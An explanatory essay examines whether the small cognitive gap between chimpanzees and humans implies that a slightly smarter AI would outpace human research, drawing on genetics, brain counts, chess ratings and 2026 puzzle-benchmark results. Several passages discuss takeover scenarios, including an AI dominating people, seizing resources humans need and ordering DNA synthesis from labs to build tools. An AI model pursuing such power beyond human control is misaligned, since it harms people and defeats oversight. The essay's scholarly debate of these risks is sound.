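# The chimpanzee-to-human comparison and whether a slightly smarter AI would outpace human research

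## The argument and its premises

Chimpanzees are close relatives of humans, and they make simple tools and learn from one another. Yet no chimpanzee community has anything resembling science, while humans have vaccines, particle physics and spacecraft. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer from this contrast that if a modest difference between the two species' minds was enough for one species to develop science and the other not to, another modest difference, between humans and a machine, could open a similar gap in what each discovers.

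The chimpanzee argument starts from the claim that a small cognitive difference separates chimpanzees from humans, who developed science. It forecasts that a small step above humans could bring a comparable gain in research output. Research output means new, correct and usable knowledge produced in a given time. Papers, citations and prizes don't count as output, just as a cook who spends a month on bread and ends with one recipe that works has produced one recipe, however many notes she took. "Slightly smarter" means somewhat better than the best human researchers at choosing and solving problems, with speed, cost and number of copies held equal. For example, if two mechanics have the same tools and working hours, the slightly smarter one more often guesses correctly which part has failed.

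### Where the argument comes from

The idea that machines might outthink their makers predates the comparison with apes. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machine thinking "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", as Luke Muehlhauser records in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, gave an argument for this expectation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

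Good argued there from engineering, without using apes, but one of his claims resembles the later argument. He conceded that a machine with only ordinary human abilities would be uneconomical, since people can already produce human brains by having children. If anyone could build one, though, he thought it fairly probable that "at double the cost" the machine could be ultraintelligent. He thus expected that going far beyond ordinary ability would add relatively little cost, but he gave no derivation for the factor of two.

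An intelligence explosion requires AI that improves AI. The philosopher David Chalmers, who restated Good's reasoning in *The Singularity*, named the assumption behind this loop the "proportionality thesis": an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The chimpanzee argument does not require this loop and, if it holds at all, applies even to a single fixed system that never modifies its own code.

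The most popular version of the chimpanzee comparison comes from the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's essay *The Cosmic Perspective* (*Natural History*, April 2007), which was not about machines. Tyson remarked that no primatologist will ever get a chimpanzee to learn the multiplication table. If small genetic differences account for our lead, he wrote, perhaps the difference in intelligence "is not so vast after all". He then imagined a life-form that is as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, and whose toddlers learn multivariable calculus.

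The essay gives no percentage. The figure came with a video of Tyson that was already circulating when Lovecraft eZine (2012) retold it as a "Disturbing Thought", putting the difference in DNA at less than two per cent. *Neil Tyson Explores the World of Primates* (2017), on the site of his programme StarTalk, gives roughly one per cent. The blog post *A Fascinatingly Disturbing Thought*, on Wanderings, imagines beings one per cent "more advanced" than humans. This treats a share of DNA as a share of ability, though nobody has shown how to convert one into the other.

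Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied the comparison to AI. In 2007 he wrote essays on how inefficient natural selection is as a designer. In May 2008 he published *My Childhood Role Model*, with a drawing that many later writers have echoed. It shows a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein near the left end of a line that continues to the right. Late that year he debated the economist Robin Hanson, and the two later published the exchange as a book. Hanson saw the arrival of humans as one of roughly four jumps in the rate of growth, alongside animal brains, farming and industry. He distrusted new theories about minds that nobody had yet observed.

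Yudkowsky's fullest statement of the argument is *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). As evidence that thinking is useful, he compares humans with chimpanzees: "we landed on the Moon and they didn't." He thinks no number of chimpanzees matches the intellectual output of one human. From this, and from experience with software, he informally ranks the ways to use computing power for minds: more minds help least, larger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most. He makes a related claim that researchers with four times the brain size would probably be a greater gain than four times as many researchers, but he admits in a footnote that this involves "considerable handwaving".

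The same report adds an argument from the fossil record. If each gain in intelligence were much harder than the last, evolution should have taken far longer over the later steps towards humans than over the earlier ones. Yudkowsky grants that the record is hard to quantify, but he sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the last. He also argues that evolution made these gains through random mutation, without foresight, so engineers who can plan ought to do at least as well.

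Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, opened *Superintelligence* (2014) by comparing humans with gorillas. He argued that a modest advantage in general intelligence gave humans language, technology and complex societies, that this advantage compounded as each generation built on the last, and that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. The *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), a layman's introduction loosely adapted from the book, illustrates the comparison with invented numbers. On a naive scale, the average person scores 100 and Einstein 200, so an AI that gains two points a year takes fifty years to get from one to the other. The FAQ then bases the scale on evolutionary time, with about fifty million years from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees and only about five million from chimpanzees to humans. Chimpanzees now score 60, the average person 98 and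 Einstein 100, so the same AI gets from the average person to Einstein in one year. The time is shorter only because the scale has changed, and the FAQ does not settle whether evolutionary time is a good measure of how far an engineer would have to go.

The latest major statement of the argument is Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, under the question *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, they agree that intelligence is not a single number but argue that "there is a clear and qualitative gap between us and the chimpanzees", and that a similar gap could separate us from something smarter.

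### The four premises

Laid out step by step, the reasoning needs four claims:

1. The cognitive difference between chimpanzees and humans is small.
2. That difference explains why only humans have science and technology.
3. A comparable step above humans is possible and would pay comparably.
4. Nothing outside thinking, such as data, experiments or time, would cancel the gain.

It is hard to show that the cognitive difference between chimpanzees and humans is small. Defenders have cited DNA, years of evolution and brain volume, but none of these measures cognition. Human brains are around four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but Yudkowsky attributes most of the cognitive difference to better algorithms, meaning how the brain processes information. The phrase "qualitative gap" is also hard to reconcile with "small". If the cognitive difference turns out to be large, the argument supports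 only the weaker, unsurprising conclusion that a much smarter AI would outpace people, though a slightly smarter one might not.

Cumulative culture is a rival to this difference as an explanation for science. Each generation inherits knowledge and technique, improves them and passes them on, so that they come to exceed what one individual could invent. Someone who bakes a loaf today relies on wheat farming, milling, yeast and the oven, all of which other people developed. The more of the Moon landing one credits to this inheritance, the less one can credit to the individual brain. Yudkowsky raises this objection against his own argument.

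For the argument to hold, a step above human intelligence must be possible and must also improve research. The size of the improvement depends on the returns to intelligence, meaning how much research output rises when the researcher's ability rises by a given amount. Returns are steep for the last clue of a hard crossword, which only a slightly better solver gets, and shallow for shelling peas, where extra ability makes little difference. Yudkowsky contrasts his own view with an "intelligence fizzle", in which the returns on an amount *w* of cognitive work grow only as log(*w*). With base-ten logarithms, ten units of work would produce one unit of improvement, a hundred would produce two and a thousand three, so each further unit would require ten times as much total work.

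Returns to intelligence may also have been steep only once. A one-time threshold is a change that brings a large benefit when it is first crossed, with no comparable benefit from going further. Learning to read, for example, gives a person access to every library, and reading a little better afterwards doesn't bring a gain of that size again. If language was such a threshold for our ancestors, the gap between chimpanzees and humans is a poor guide to what the next increase in intelligence would bring.

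The premise about data, experiments and time concerns everything a researcher needs besides thought. Sensors, such as eyes, telescopes and sequencing machines, bring a mind information about the world, and actuators, such as hands, laboratory robots and factories, let it change the world. Good had already written in 1965 that his machine would learn from experience only if its designers had connected it adequately to its "sensorium and motorium". Thought and equipment may be complements, meaning that more of one raises the gain from more of the other, just as a gardener gets more from an extra packet of seed when there is also extra water.

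When inputs are complements, one can become a bottleneck, limiting output however much the others grow. Yudkowsky gives an example in a passage on brains that applies equally well to laboratories. Every meal needs a hot dog and a bun. Each bun takes one unit of effort, but the first hot dog takes one unit, the second two, the third three, and so on. Nine meals then take 54 units, 9 for the buns and 45 for the hot dogs. If a magical factory made the buns without any effort, ten hot dogs alone would take 55 units, so the same 54 would still not be enough for a tenth meal. The objection that slow experiments would hold back a brilliant machine has the same structure, with thinking in place of the buns and experiments in place of the hot dogs.

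Defenders reply that a clever enough researcher finds ways around bottlenecks. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some with a turnaround of seventy-two hours, and uses the proteins they make to build better tools. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that capabilities can run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but they see no reason why these should occur close to the human level.

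### Three conclusions from one comparison

Writers have used the distance between humans and other animals to argue that a smarter AI would be incomprehensible to us, that it would out-research us, and that it would dominate us. Tyson's example of toddlers who learn calculus illustrates the claim about incomprehension. Bostrom's gorilla comparison is about domination, as is Vernor Vinge's statement in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that such a machine would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The FAQ combines the claims about incomprehension and domination in its example of humans who keep lions in zoos and play a game that no lion can comprehend.

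The claim about research could be true even if the other two were false. A student can follow a proof she would never have found, so a machine could out-research people and still explain its results to them. It could also out-research them and stay under their control. Good included this condition in his most famous sentence, writing that the machine would be the last invention people need make if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Cleverness does not guarantee power either. In the FAQ's example, a lone human among lions, with no materials to build anything, gets torn to shreds. The conclusion of the chimpanzee argument is only the claim about research, which is the easiest of the three to check against evidence because human research has left a long record.

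The argument matters for catastrophic risk because weapons, defences and new AI systems all come out of research. If slightly greater ability produced far more research, whoever controlled the first such system, or the system itself if nobody did, could hold technologies that no one else had examined or learned to counter. People would also have little warning. The FAQ gives two invented scales, on which AI takes either fifty years or one year to go from average human ability to Einstein's level. Fifty years would be enough to test it and build institutions around it. A large lead does harm only if it is put to harmful use, and Yudkowsky says that the outcome would depend strictly on the AI's goals. The Singularity Institute, as his organisation was then called, worried about indifference rather than malice, because an indifferent machine might take the scarce resources that humans need to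 survive and use them for something else.

### One scientist or all of them

Outdoing science as a whole is a much larger task than outdoing the best living scientist. An AI slightly better than the best physicist would outperform that physicist, but to outpace physics it would have to outperform all physicists combined, with their instruments, their students and their habit of correcting one another.

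Defenders of the argument sometimes switch between two comparisons without saying so. They compare one mind with many when they say that no number of chimpanzees equals a human, but many with many when they cite the Moon landing. Two facts that Yudkowsky lists complicate any attempt to credit the landing to better brains: there are far more humans than chimpanzees, and humans communicate with each other far better. The closest parallel to humans and chimpanzees would therefore be a population of AI researchers, as numerous as the human ones and each slightly better, working alongside human researchers. A single machine that is slightly better than one person, works at the same speed and has no copies is a much weaker competitor, and the comparison between the species gives no direct evidence of how it would fare against all human researchers together.

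## What "slightly smarter" can mean

According to the chimpanzee argument, the difference in intelligence between chimpanzees and humans is small, and an AI could be smarter than us by the same amount. Whether a difference is small depends on the scale. A one-degree change in temperature is small on a thermometer, but it can determine whether a lake freezes. The argument works only if intelligence is similar, so that a small increase in intelligence produces a large change in results. This requires a scale for intelligence that is separate from those results, just as we can measure temperature without checking whether the lake has frozen.

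### Rankings, units and results

A ranking of minds gives their order but not the distances between them. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 rank three minds in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 100, but the upper step is one unit in the first case and ninety-eight in the second. A step above humans "comparable" to the step from chimpanzees to humans therefore has no definite size unless the scale has equal units, as a scale of seconds does.

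Intelligence tests, the most familiar way to measure intelligence, give something close to a ranking. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and space the points so that about two thirds of people score between 85 and 115. A score shows where someone stands among other people. It doesn't show whether going from 85 to 100 takes as much extra ability as going from 115 to 130, and it has no obvious meaning for a chimpanzee or a machine, because neither was in the comparison group.

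Inputs such as neurons, energy or computing power do have equal units, and one can count them without looking at what a mind achieves. But they are a poor guide to ability. Elephants, for example, have bigger brains than people but have not developed science. In 2017 the technology writer Kevin Kelly asked AI experts for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially, and he concluded that only the inputs were. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and in the complexity of algorithms, so the levels arrive at a steady pace. Whether progress looks explosive or gradual therefore depends on whether one counts computations or levels of ability.

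Intelligence could also be measured by its effects, meaning what a mind gets done, but judging it by research output makes the argument circular. The argument claims that research output *R*(*x*) rises steeply with a researcher's ability *x*, so that a small increase in *x* brings a large increase in *R*(*x*). If ability is defined as output, then *R*(*x*) = *x*, and each additional unit of ability brings one more unit of output. A slightly smarter AI would by definition produce slightly more research. The difference between humans and chimpanzees would also be enormous, since chimpanzees have no science, and the premise that it is small would be false.

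A defender can make the same mistake in the other direction by inferring from the Moon landing that humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees, then using that greater intelligence to explain the Moon landing. This reasoning is circular, like saying that a pill causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky uses another measure of intelligence, the distance between brain designs, when he draws a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein on one line. In his essay, reproduced on Read the Sequences, he says the village idiot and Einstein are a tiny distance apart "in the space of brain designs". Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he thinks any genetic differences between them are minor, like tweaks to an engine. A chimpanzee's design is much further away. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell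 the two men apart.

Yudkowsky drew the line to correct a picture he considered parochial. People deal only with other people in everyday life, so the village idiot seems to be at the bottom of the scale and Einstein at the top. He cites Carl Shulman's observation that some academics seemed to space the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot, the average person, the professor and Einstein evenly, with an enhanced "transhuman" just below Einstein. When Yudkowsky showed his own version at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right".

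Hofstadter's objection makes sense if distance on the line represents achievement, and Yudkowsky's drawing makes sense if it represents differences in brain design, so the two men may not have disagreed about brains. The line has no units, and nobody knows how to count the steps between one brain design and another.

Readers have also drawn two lessons from it. One is that intelligence can go far beyond Einstein's, which could be true however far he is from the village idiot. The other is that an AI that reaches the village idiot's level will pass Einstein soon afterwards. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from the village idiot to Einstein, though he pointed out that this stage had so far taken less than 7 per cent of AI's seventy-five years.

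### Better designs and better copies

Katja Grace (2015) described a gap in the lesson about speed in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, published on the site AI Impacts. The lesson rests on the inference that, because human brains are similar, only a little design work separates a dull mind from a brilliant one. Grace replied that the smartest people may instead have better-built brains of the same design.

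She asks the reader to imagine a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. An enthusiast is building his own car, which is still slower than all of them. He concludes that once it reaches two miles per hour, it will soon be going fast. But a slow rocket car may be slow because its fuel tank has a hole in it. The repair takes an afternoon because someone else has already done nearly all of the design work for a fast car. The enthusiast's car has no such design behind it, so getting it to the same speed could take two centuries.

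Grace also offers a deliberately absurd example. A dead person's brain can closely resemble a living one, and AI passed the level of a dead human long ago, but nobody concluded that it was about to pass living humans. One commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed and said this was her point, since a similar structure can hide an important difference.

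Grace also replies with a biological argument. Natural selection keeps removing mutations that harm the brain, but new ones keep appearing. If these mutations cause much of the variation in human intelligence, the balance between the two processes determines how widely people differ. The spread would then be the same whether improving the design was easy or nearly impossible, so it is not evidence of how hard the engineering is. Grace allows an exception if the harm done by a typical mutation happens to match the difficulty of the next improvement in design, and she says that knowing more about the sources of the variation might support a stronger conclusion.

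Grace's reply weakens the inference from the village idiot to Einstein, but it weakens the comparison with chimpanzees much less. She tells another commenter that the distance from the best chimpanzee to the best human would come from improvements in design, since defects can't explain it. That commenter thought evolution had put little pressure on intelligence. Grace accepts that if so, this distance should be fairly small too, but she doesn't concede the premise.

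### How wide the human range is in chess

Chess allows a more exact check, because players have numerical ratings and computers have played at every level. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Magnus Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range is wide. Under the Elo system, a beginner is rated about 300, a novice about 800 and an expert at least 2000. The highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect chess machine would be rated about 3600.

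Elo ratings turn into predictions through a formula. If one player has a rating *d* points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. For a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56.2, so *E* is 1/57.2, or about 1.7 per cent. In a hundred games the weaker player would expect fewer than two points, for example from three draws and ninety-seven losses. Vinding gives about 1.5 per cent. The exact gap between Carlsen's record and a ceiling of 3600 is 718 points, for which the formula gives 1.6.

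On these figures, the best human is about 2,580 points above a beginner and only about 720 below perfection. Yudkowsky's line would instead lead us to expect people to be bunched together, with most of the scale above them.

The ceiling of 3600 is probably too low. On rating lists for chess programs, such as the one the volunteer group CCRL maintains, the best versions of Stockfish are already somewhat above it. These programs mostly play one another, so their ratings aren't exactly comparable to human ones. But Vinding's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because there would be more room above Carlsen than below him only if perfect play deserved a rating above roughly 5460.

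A more serious doubt is whether research resembles chess. A game of chess has a best possible result, and a careful player can often draw against a much stronger one, so ratings bunch together near the top. Nobody knows of a similar limit on discoveries. Elo points also measure results against opponents, so the chess figures don't show how much the players' brains differ.

Vinding adds a historical measure. Computers first beat a human novice at chess in the 1950s and the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Crossing that range took more than four decades, better software and about a million times more computing power, or about twenty doublings. The range is also some two thousand Elo points wide, and whether it counts as small depends on which of these measures one uses.

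### A faster crossing in 2026

AI crossed another range measured against human performance much faster in 2026. ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize released in March, is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. The best AI score at launch was 0.50 per cent, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the April revision of ARC Prize's paper on the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

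That score comes from the Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model each turn of the game and keeps its notes. ARC Prize gives every company's model the same Standard harness so that scores are comparable. It also tested Astra with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping hidden reasoning between turns and condensing long conversations, and Astra scored 99.9 per cent. Some press reports compared this figure with the 7.8 per cent of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol got its score on the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent.

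Later results are higher still. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a December report on a small technology site, lists scores on the Standard harness of 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 70.3 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 per cent with OpenAI's adapter. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent without an adapter and 97.5 per cent with one. OpenAI had launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

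These games compare Astra with ordinary people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't selected for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra at its highest effort setting needed fewer moves than the median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It therefore learned the games with less trial and error than a typical successful player. But the test had no scale from the typical player to the best scientists, so it can't show where Astra would be on one.

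The scores are also a poor measure of how far AI is from matching people. ARC Prize found that a leading model that grasps the rules of a game generally plays it about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people even after it could solve the games. Because performance is close to all-or-nothing, a modest improvement in grasping rules could produce a big jump in the score.

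Higher spending didn't bring better scores either. On the Standard harness, Astra's best run cost about $26,000, less than two runs that scored lower. Its low-effort run cost about $38,000 and scored 17.5 per cent, and a run with no reasoning effort cost nearly $50,000 and scored 35.2 per cent.

A commenter suggested to Grace that computers might quickly become better copies of their own design. She answered that broken things are easy to improve because a good design already exists, and that it would be strange for a field as busy as AI to have a good design but only broken copies that anyone could easily fix. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes such an easy repair. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once OpenAI enabled two settings that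 let it retain its reasoning and condense its history. Part of the rapid rise in scores on such tests may therefore come from repairs, although the climb from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent on the same harness needs another explanation.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at its launch that people might look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize doesn't make this claim. It reserves the term for a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real research often lacks. Faisal reports that ARC Prize is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether a system can come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

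### One number or many

All of these comparisons assume that minds can be ranked, which Kelly denies. He lists eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla, and says science has no correct ranking of them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Calculators already beat everyone at arithmetic. He concludes that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, that a designer who improves some must give up others, and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase.

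In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) make the objection more carefully. A single intelligence score would require dividing thinking into types of task, deciding how much each matters, measuring performance on each and combining the results. They argue that for any way of doing this, there is another, about equally plausible, that gives a very different score. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, with occasional mistakes that hardly any person would make. They conclude that a system's general ability can't be judged from one silly error or from an excellent result on one kind of test.

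Whether an AI is smarter than a scientist can depend on how much weight each skill gets. In an invented example, an AI scores 9 out of 10 for mathematics and 3 for planning experiments, while a scientist scores 6 and 7. The AI has the higher weighted average, 7.2 to 6.3, if mathematics counts for 70 per cent, but the scientist does, 6.7 to 4.8, if it counts for 30 per cent. A theoretical physicist and a cell biologist might reasonably choose different weights.

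Yudkowsky and Soares also reject a single number for intelligence, but they reply on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that humans still far surpass chimpanzees. They add that an AI could likewise have odd limitations and still surpass humans.

The reply works against Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless. If one mind is better than another at every skill that matters for a task, it scores higher overall under any weights, and humans are roughly in this position relative to chimpanzees at the skills science requires. The reply is weaker for an AI that is only *slightly* smarter, because a small lead can become a deficit when the weights change, as it does in the example, while a large lead survives almost any choice of weights. The objection is therefore strongest in the case the chimpanzee argument is about. An order that holds under all weights also doesn't show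 how big the steps are, so the reply can't establish that the step from chimpanzees to humans was small.

### A working definition

For research, it is most useful to compare an AI with the best human researchers in the same field, given the same data, equipment and working hours. Judges could give both sides problems from projects that other scientists have finished but not yet published, so that the judges know the answers but the contestants don't. They could also ask both sides to pick the most promising projects from a list of projects whose outcomes are already known. An AI counts as slightly smarter if it does better at both tasks by a margin like the one between the best researcher in the field and the other leading ones, with speed, cost and the number of copies held equal as before. This comparison leaves out abilities that are irrelevant to research, and because the AI has to be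 ahead at both tasks, the result doesn't depend on how the judges weigh them.

This definition isn't circular, because solving problems with known answers is separate from producing new knowledge. An AI that solves 55 test problems when the best human solves 50 might produce a tenth more research. It might produce far more if the extra problems are the kind that hold up work on many others, or hardly any more if everyone in the field is waiting for the same slow experiment.

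A chimpanzee would score zero in this contest, so the step from chimpanzees to humans isn't slight in the same sense. Defenders who call both steps small have to measure the first by something else, such as the design of the brain. They then have to show that a design change no larger than that would take a mind well past the best human researchers.

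## How far apart chimpanzees and humans are

Defenders of the first premise, that the cognitive difference between chimpanzees and humans is small, have pointed to DNA and brain size. Behaviour is more direct evidence of cognition than either, but it is harder to compare fairly because a test that suits people may not suit apes.

### Genes

The popular figures of one and two per cent come from comparing DNA letter by letter. A genome is a chain of about three billion chemical units, which geneticists write with the letters A, C, G and T. The Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium (2005) published a draft of one chimpanzee's genome in *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome*. The consortium lined up about 2.4 billion letters with their human counterparts and found a different letter at 1.23 per cent of positions. Some of those positions also vary among people or among chimpanzees,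 and excluding them leaves a difference between the species of at most about 1.06 per cent.

That count covers only single-letter differences. One species may also have a whole stretch of DNA that the other lacks. In *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, Varki and Altheide added about 90 million letters in such stretches to some 35 million single-letter differences and got a total difference of about 4 per cent.

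The early drafts had gaps, mostly where the same sequence repeats many times. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) filled nearly all of them for six ape species, using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA at once. They found that 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome doesn't line up one-to-one with the genome they compared it with. The Panda's Thumb's *Human and Chimpanzee* (2025) gives 13.3 per cent for the unmatched letters between humans and chimpanzees, and as much as 14.9 per cent with single-letter differences included. Yoo and colleagues attribute some of the unmatched DNA to their methods, since software can fail to match repetitive DNA even where a counterpart exists.

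The low and high figures are both valid, but they count different things. In the Panda's Thumb article, the chemist Martin Neukamm illustrates this with two sequences about 60 letters long. They differ in one letter, and one of them has nine extra letters in a row. A single mutation typically adds such a stretch, so counting mutations gives two differences, or 3.3 per cent, while counting letters gives ten, or 16.7 per cent. Biologists count mutations to judge how closely two species are related.

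Counting letters also gives large differences within a species. Yoo and colleagues sequenced only one chimpanzee, and the two copies of its genome, one from each parent, differ by 8.8 per cent. The 13.3 per cent difference between humans and chimpanzees is only about one and a half times as large. There is no reason to infer a difference in intelligence from that figure, since nobody would infer one from the 8.8 per cent.

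The measured difference also depends on the unit of comparison. The consortium found that about 29 per cent of proteins are identical in the two species, so about 71 per cent differ, but the typical protein differs in only two of its amino acids.

All these percentages give every letter or protein equal weight, so none of them can measure cognition. The consortium attributes most of the differences to random drift, in which mutations spread by chance without helping the animal. A few changes, however, matter a great deal. In Live Science's *Do humans and chimps really share nearly 99% of their DNA?*, geneticists explain that most of the differences lie outside the parts of DNA that code for proteins. Some of this other DNA controls when, where and how much of a protein the body makes, so a small change there can alter an animal a lot, just as deleting the word "not" from a contract can reverse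 what someone owes.

Yoo and colleagues also list several genes, such as *NOTCH2NL*, that only humans have and that biologists associate with the evolution of the frontal cortex, the part of the brain behind the forehead. Such a gene takes up a tiny share of the genome, however much it affects the brain. The genetic evidence therefore shows that the two species are close relatives, whose ancestors separated around six million years ago, but it doesn't show how much they differ cognitively.

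### Brains

Yudkowsky estimates that human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees, while *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) gives a figure of roughly three times the size of great apes' brains.

Human brains have about three and a half times the mass of chimpanzee brains. Adult human brains usually weigh about 1.3 to 1.4 kilograms, and chimpanzee brains weigh just under 0.4. A ratio of four rounds this up. A ratio of three is fair for great apes as a group, because the group includes gorillas, whose brains weigh about half a kilogram.

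Humans have about three times as many neurons, the cells that process information, as chimpanzees. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* gives about 86 billion neurons for humans and an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees. One way to count neurons is to dissolve brain tissue into a liquid of free-floating cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, count them in a few small samples and use those counts to calculate the total for the tissue.

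The ratio is smaller again in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which people rely on for planning and reasoning. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives about 16 billion neurons for the human cortex, and *The elephant brain in numbers* gives about 8 billion for the chimpanzee's, which would make the ratio about 2. But three studies of the human cortex found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, so the ratio could be anywhere from 1.3 to 2.6. The chimpanzee figures are also estimates rather than direct counts.

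Suzana Herculano-Houzel, a neuroscientist whose counts underlie many of these numbers, concludes that the human brain is an ordinary large primate brain. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, she and her colleagues report that it follows every rule they have found for primates. It has the mass expected of a primate with that many neurons. The share of its neurons in the cortex is also as expected, and some other primates have a higher share. The human brain is remarkable only for its total number of neurons, which is the highest of any primate.

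*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes this as linear scaling. Among primates, a brain with twice as many neurons has roughly twice the mass, because the neurons stay about the same size. In rodents, neurons get bigger as they get more numerous, so brain mass increases faster than the number of neurons.

This finding partly supports the premise, because it suggests that the human brain is an enlarged version of an existing design rather than a new one. But a threefold increase is not obviously small, so anyone who measures the difference in neurons has to explain why it counts as slight.

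Neuron counts also leave out how the neurons connect. Brains with similar counts may work very differently, just as two identical computers can run very different programs. Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues say researchers still have to compare synapses (the junctions between neurons) and patterns of connection across species, among other things. Total counts can also mislead because they don't show where the neurons are. Elephants have about 251 billion neurons, nearly three times as many as people, but only 5.6 billion of them are in the cortex.

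### Apes and toddlers

Herrmann and colleagues compared behaviour directly by giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The chimpanzees lived in sanctuaries in Uganda and the Republic of Congo. They were 3 to 21 years old, with an average age of 10, so many weren't yet adults. The children had been talking for about a year.

The researchers tested two explanations of human abilities. If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, children should outperform apes by a similar amount on every kind of task. If people evolved special skills for learning from one another, there should be an age, some years before school, when children are no better than apes at dealing with objects but already much better at dealing with others.

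Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks, over several days. Ten tasks were about the physical world, and in most of them the participant had to find a hidden treat or choose between amounts or tools. Six were about other individuals, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. The average scores on the physical tasks were the same for children and chimpanzees, but on the social tasks the children scored about twice as high. These are the averages and some of the individual results, as percentages of correct responses:

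| Task | Children | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68 | 68 |
| Keeping track of a treat as its container moves | 57 | 70 |
| Comparing amounts after the experimenter adds to them | 64 | 69 |
| Using a stick to reach a treat | 23 | 74 |
| Finding a treat from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 |
| All social tasks | 74 | 36 |
| Copying a solution after a demonstration | 86 | 10 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 |
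| Pointing to show where a treat is | 72 | 74 |

The orangutans averaged 59 per cent on the physical tasks and 33 per cent on the social ones. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that general intelligence can't explain the pattern, because it should have put the children ahead on the physical tasks too. They favour the explanation that people evolved special skills for taking part in a culture.

They also point to a result that fits this explanation less well. The children beat the chimpanzees on all three physical tasks that required working out a cause before acting, such as finding a treat by noticing which container rattled. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that humans may be especially good at understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. That explanation is more relevant to science, much of which consists of finding causes nobody can see, such as germs.

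In many tasks, a participant choosing at random would be right a half or a third of the time. Such tasks made up 90 per cent of the physical set but only a third of the social one, so the chimpanzees' averages of 68 on the physical set and 36 on the social one don't mean that they understand objects twice as well as they understand others. Lucky guesses also narrow the gap between species on these tasks, because even a participant who understands nothing scores well above zero.

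The apes may also have been at a disadvantage in the social tasks because humans designed and ran the tests. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with the same social tasks, it made no apparent difference whether a human or another ape took part. They also measured how readily each participant approached new people and objects, and the children were shyer than the apes.

### What a toddler can stand in for

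The equal scores on the physical tasks partly result from the study's design. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes a statement from the journal *Science* that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. Six-year-olds would very probably have outscored the chimpanzees on both the physical and the social tasks.

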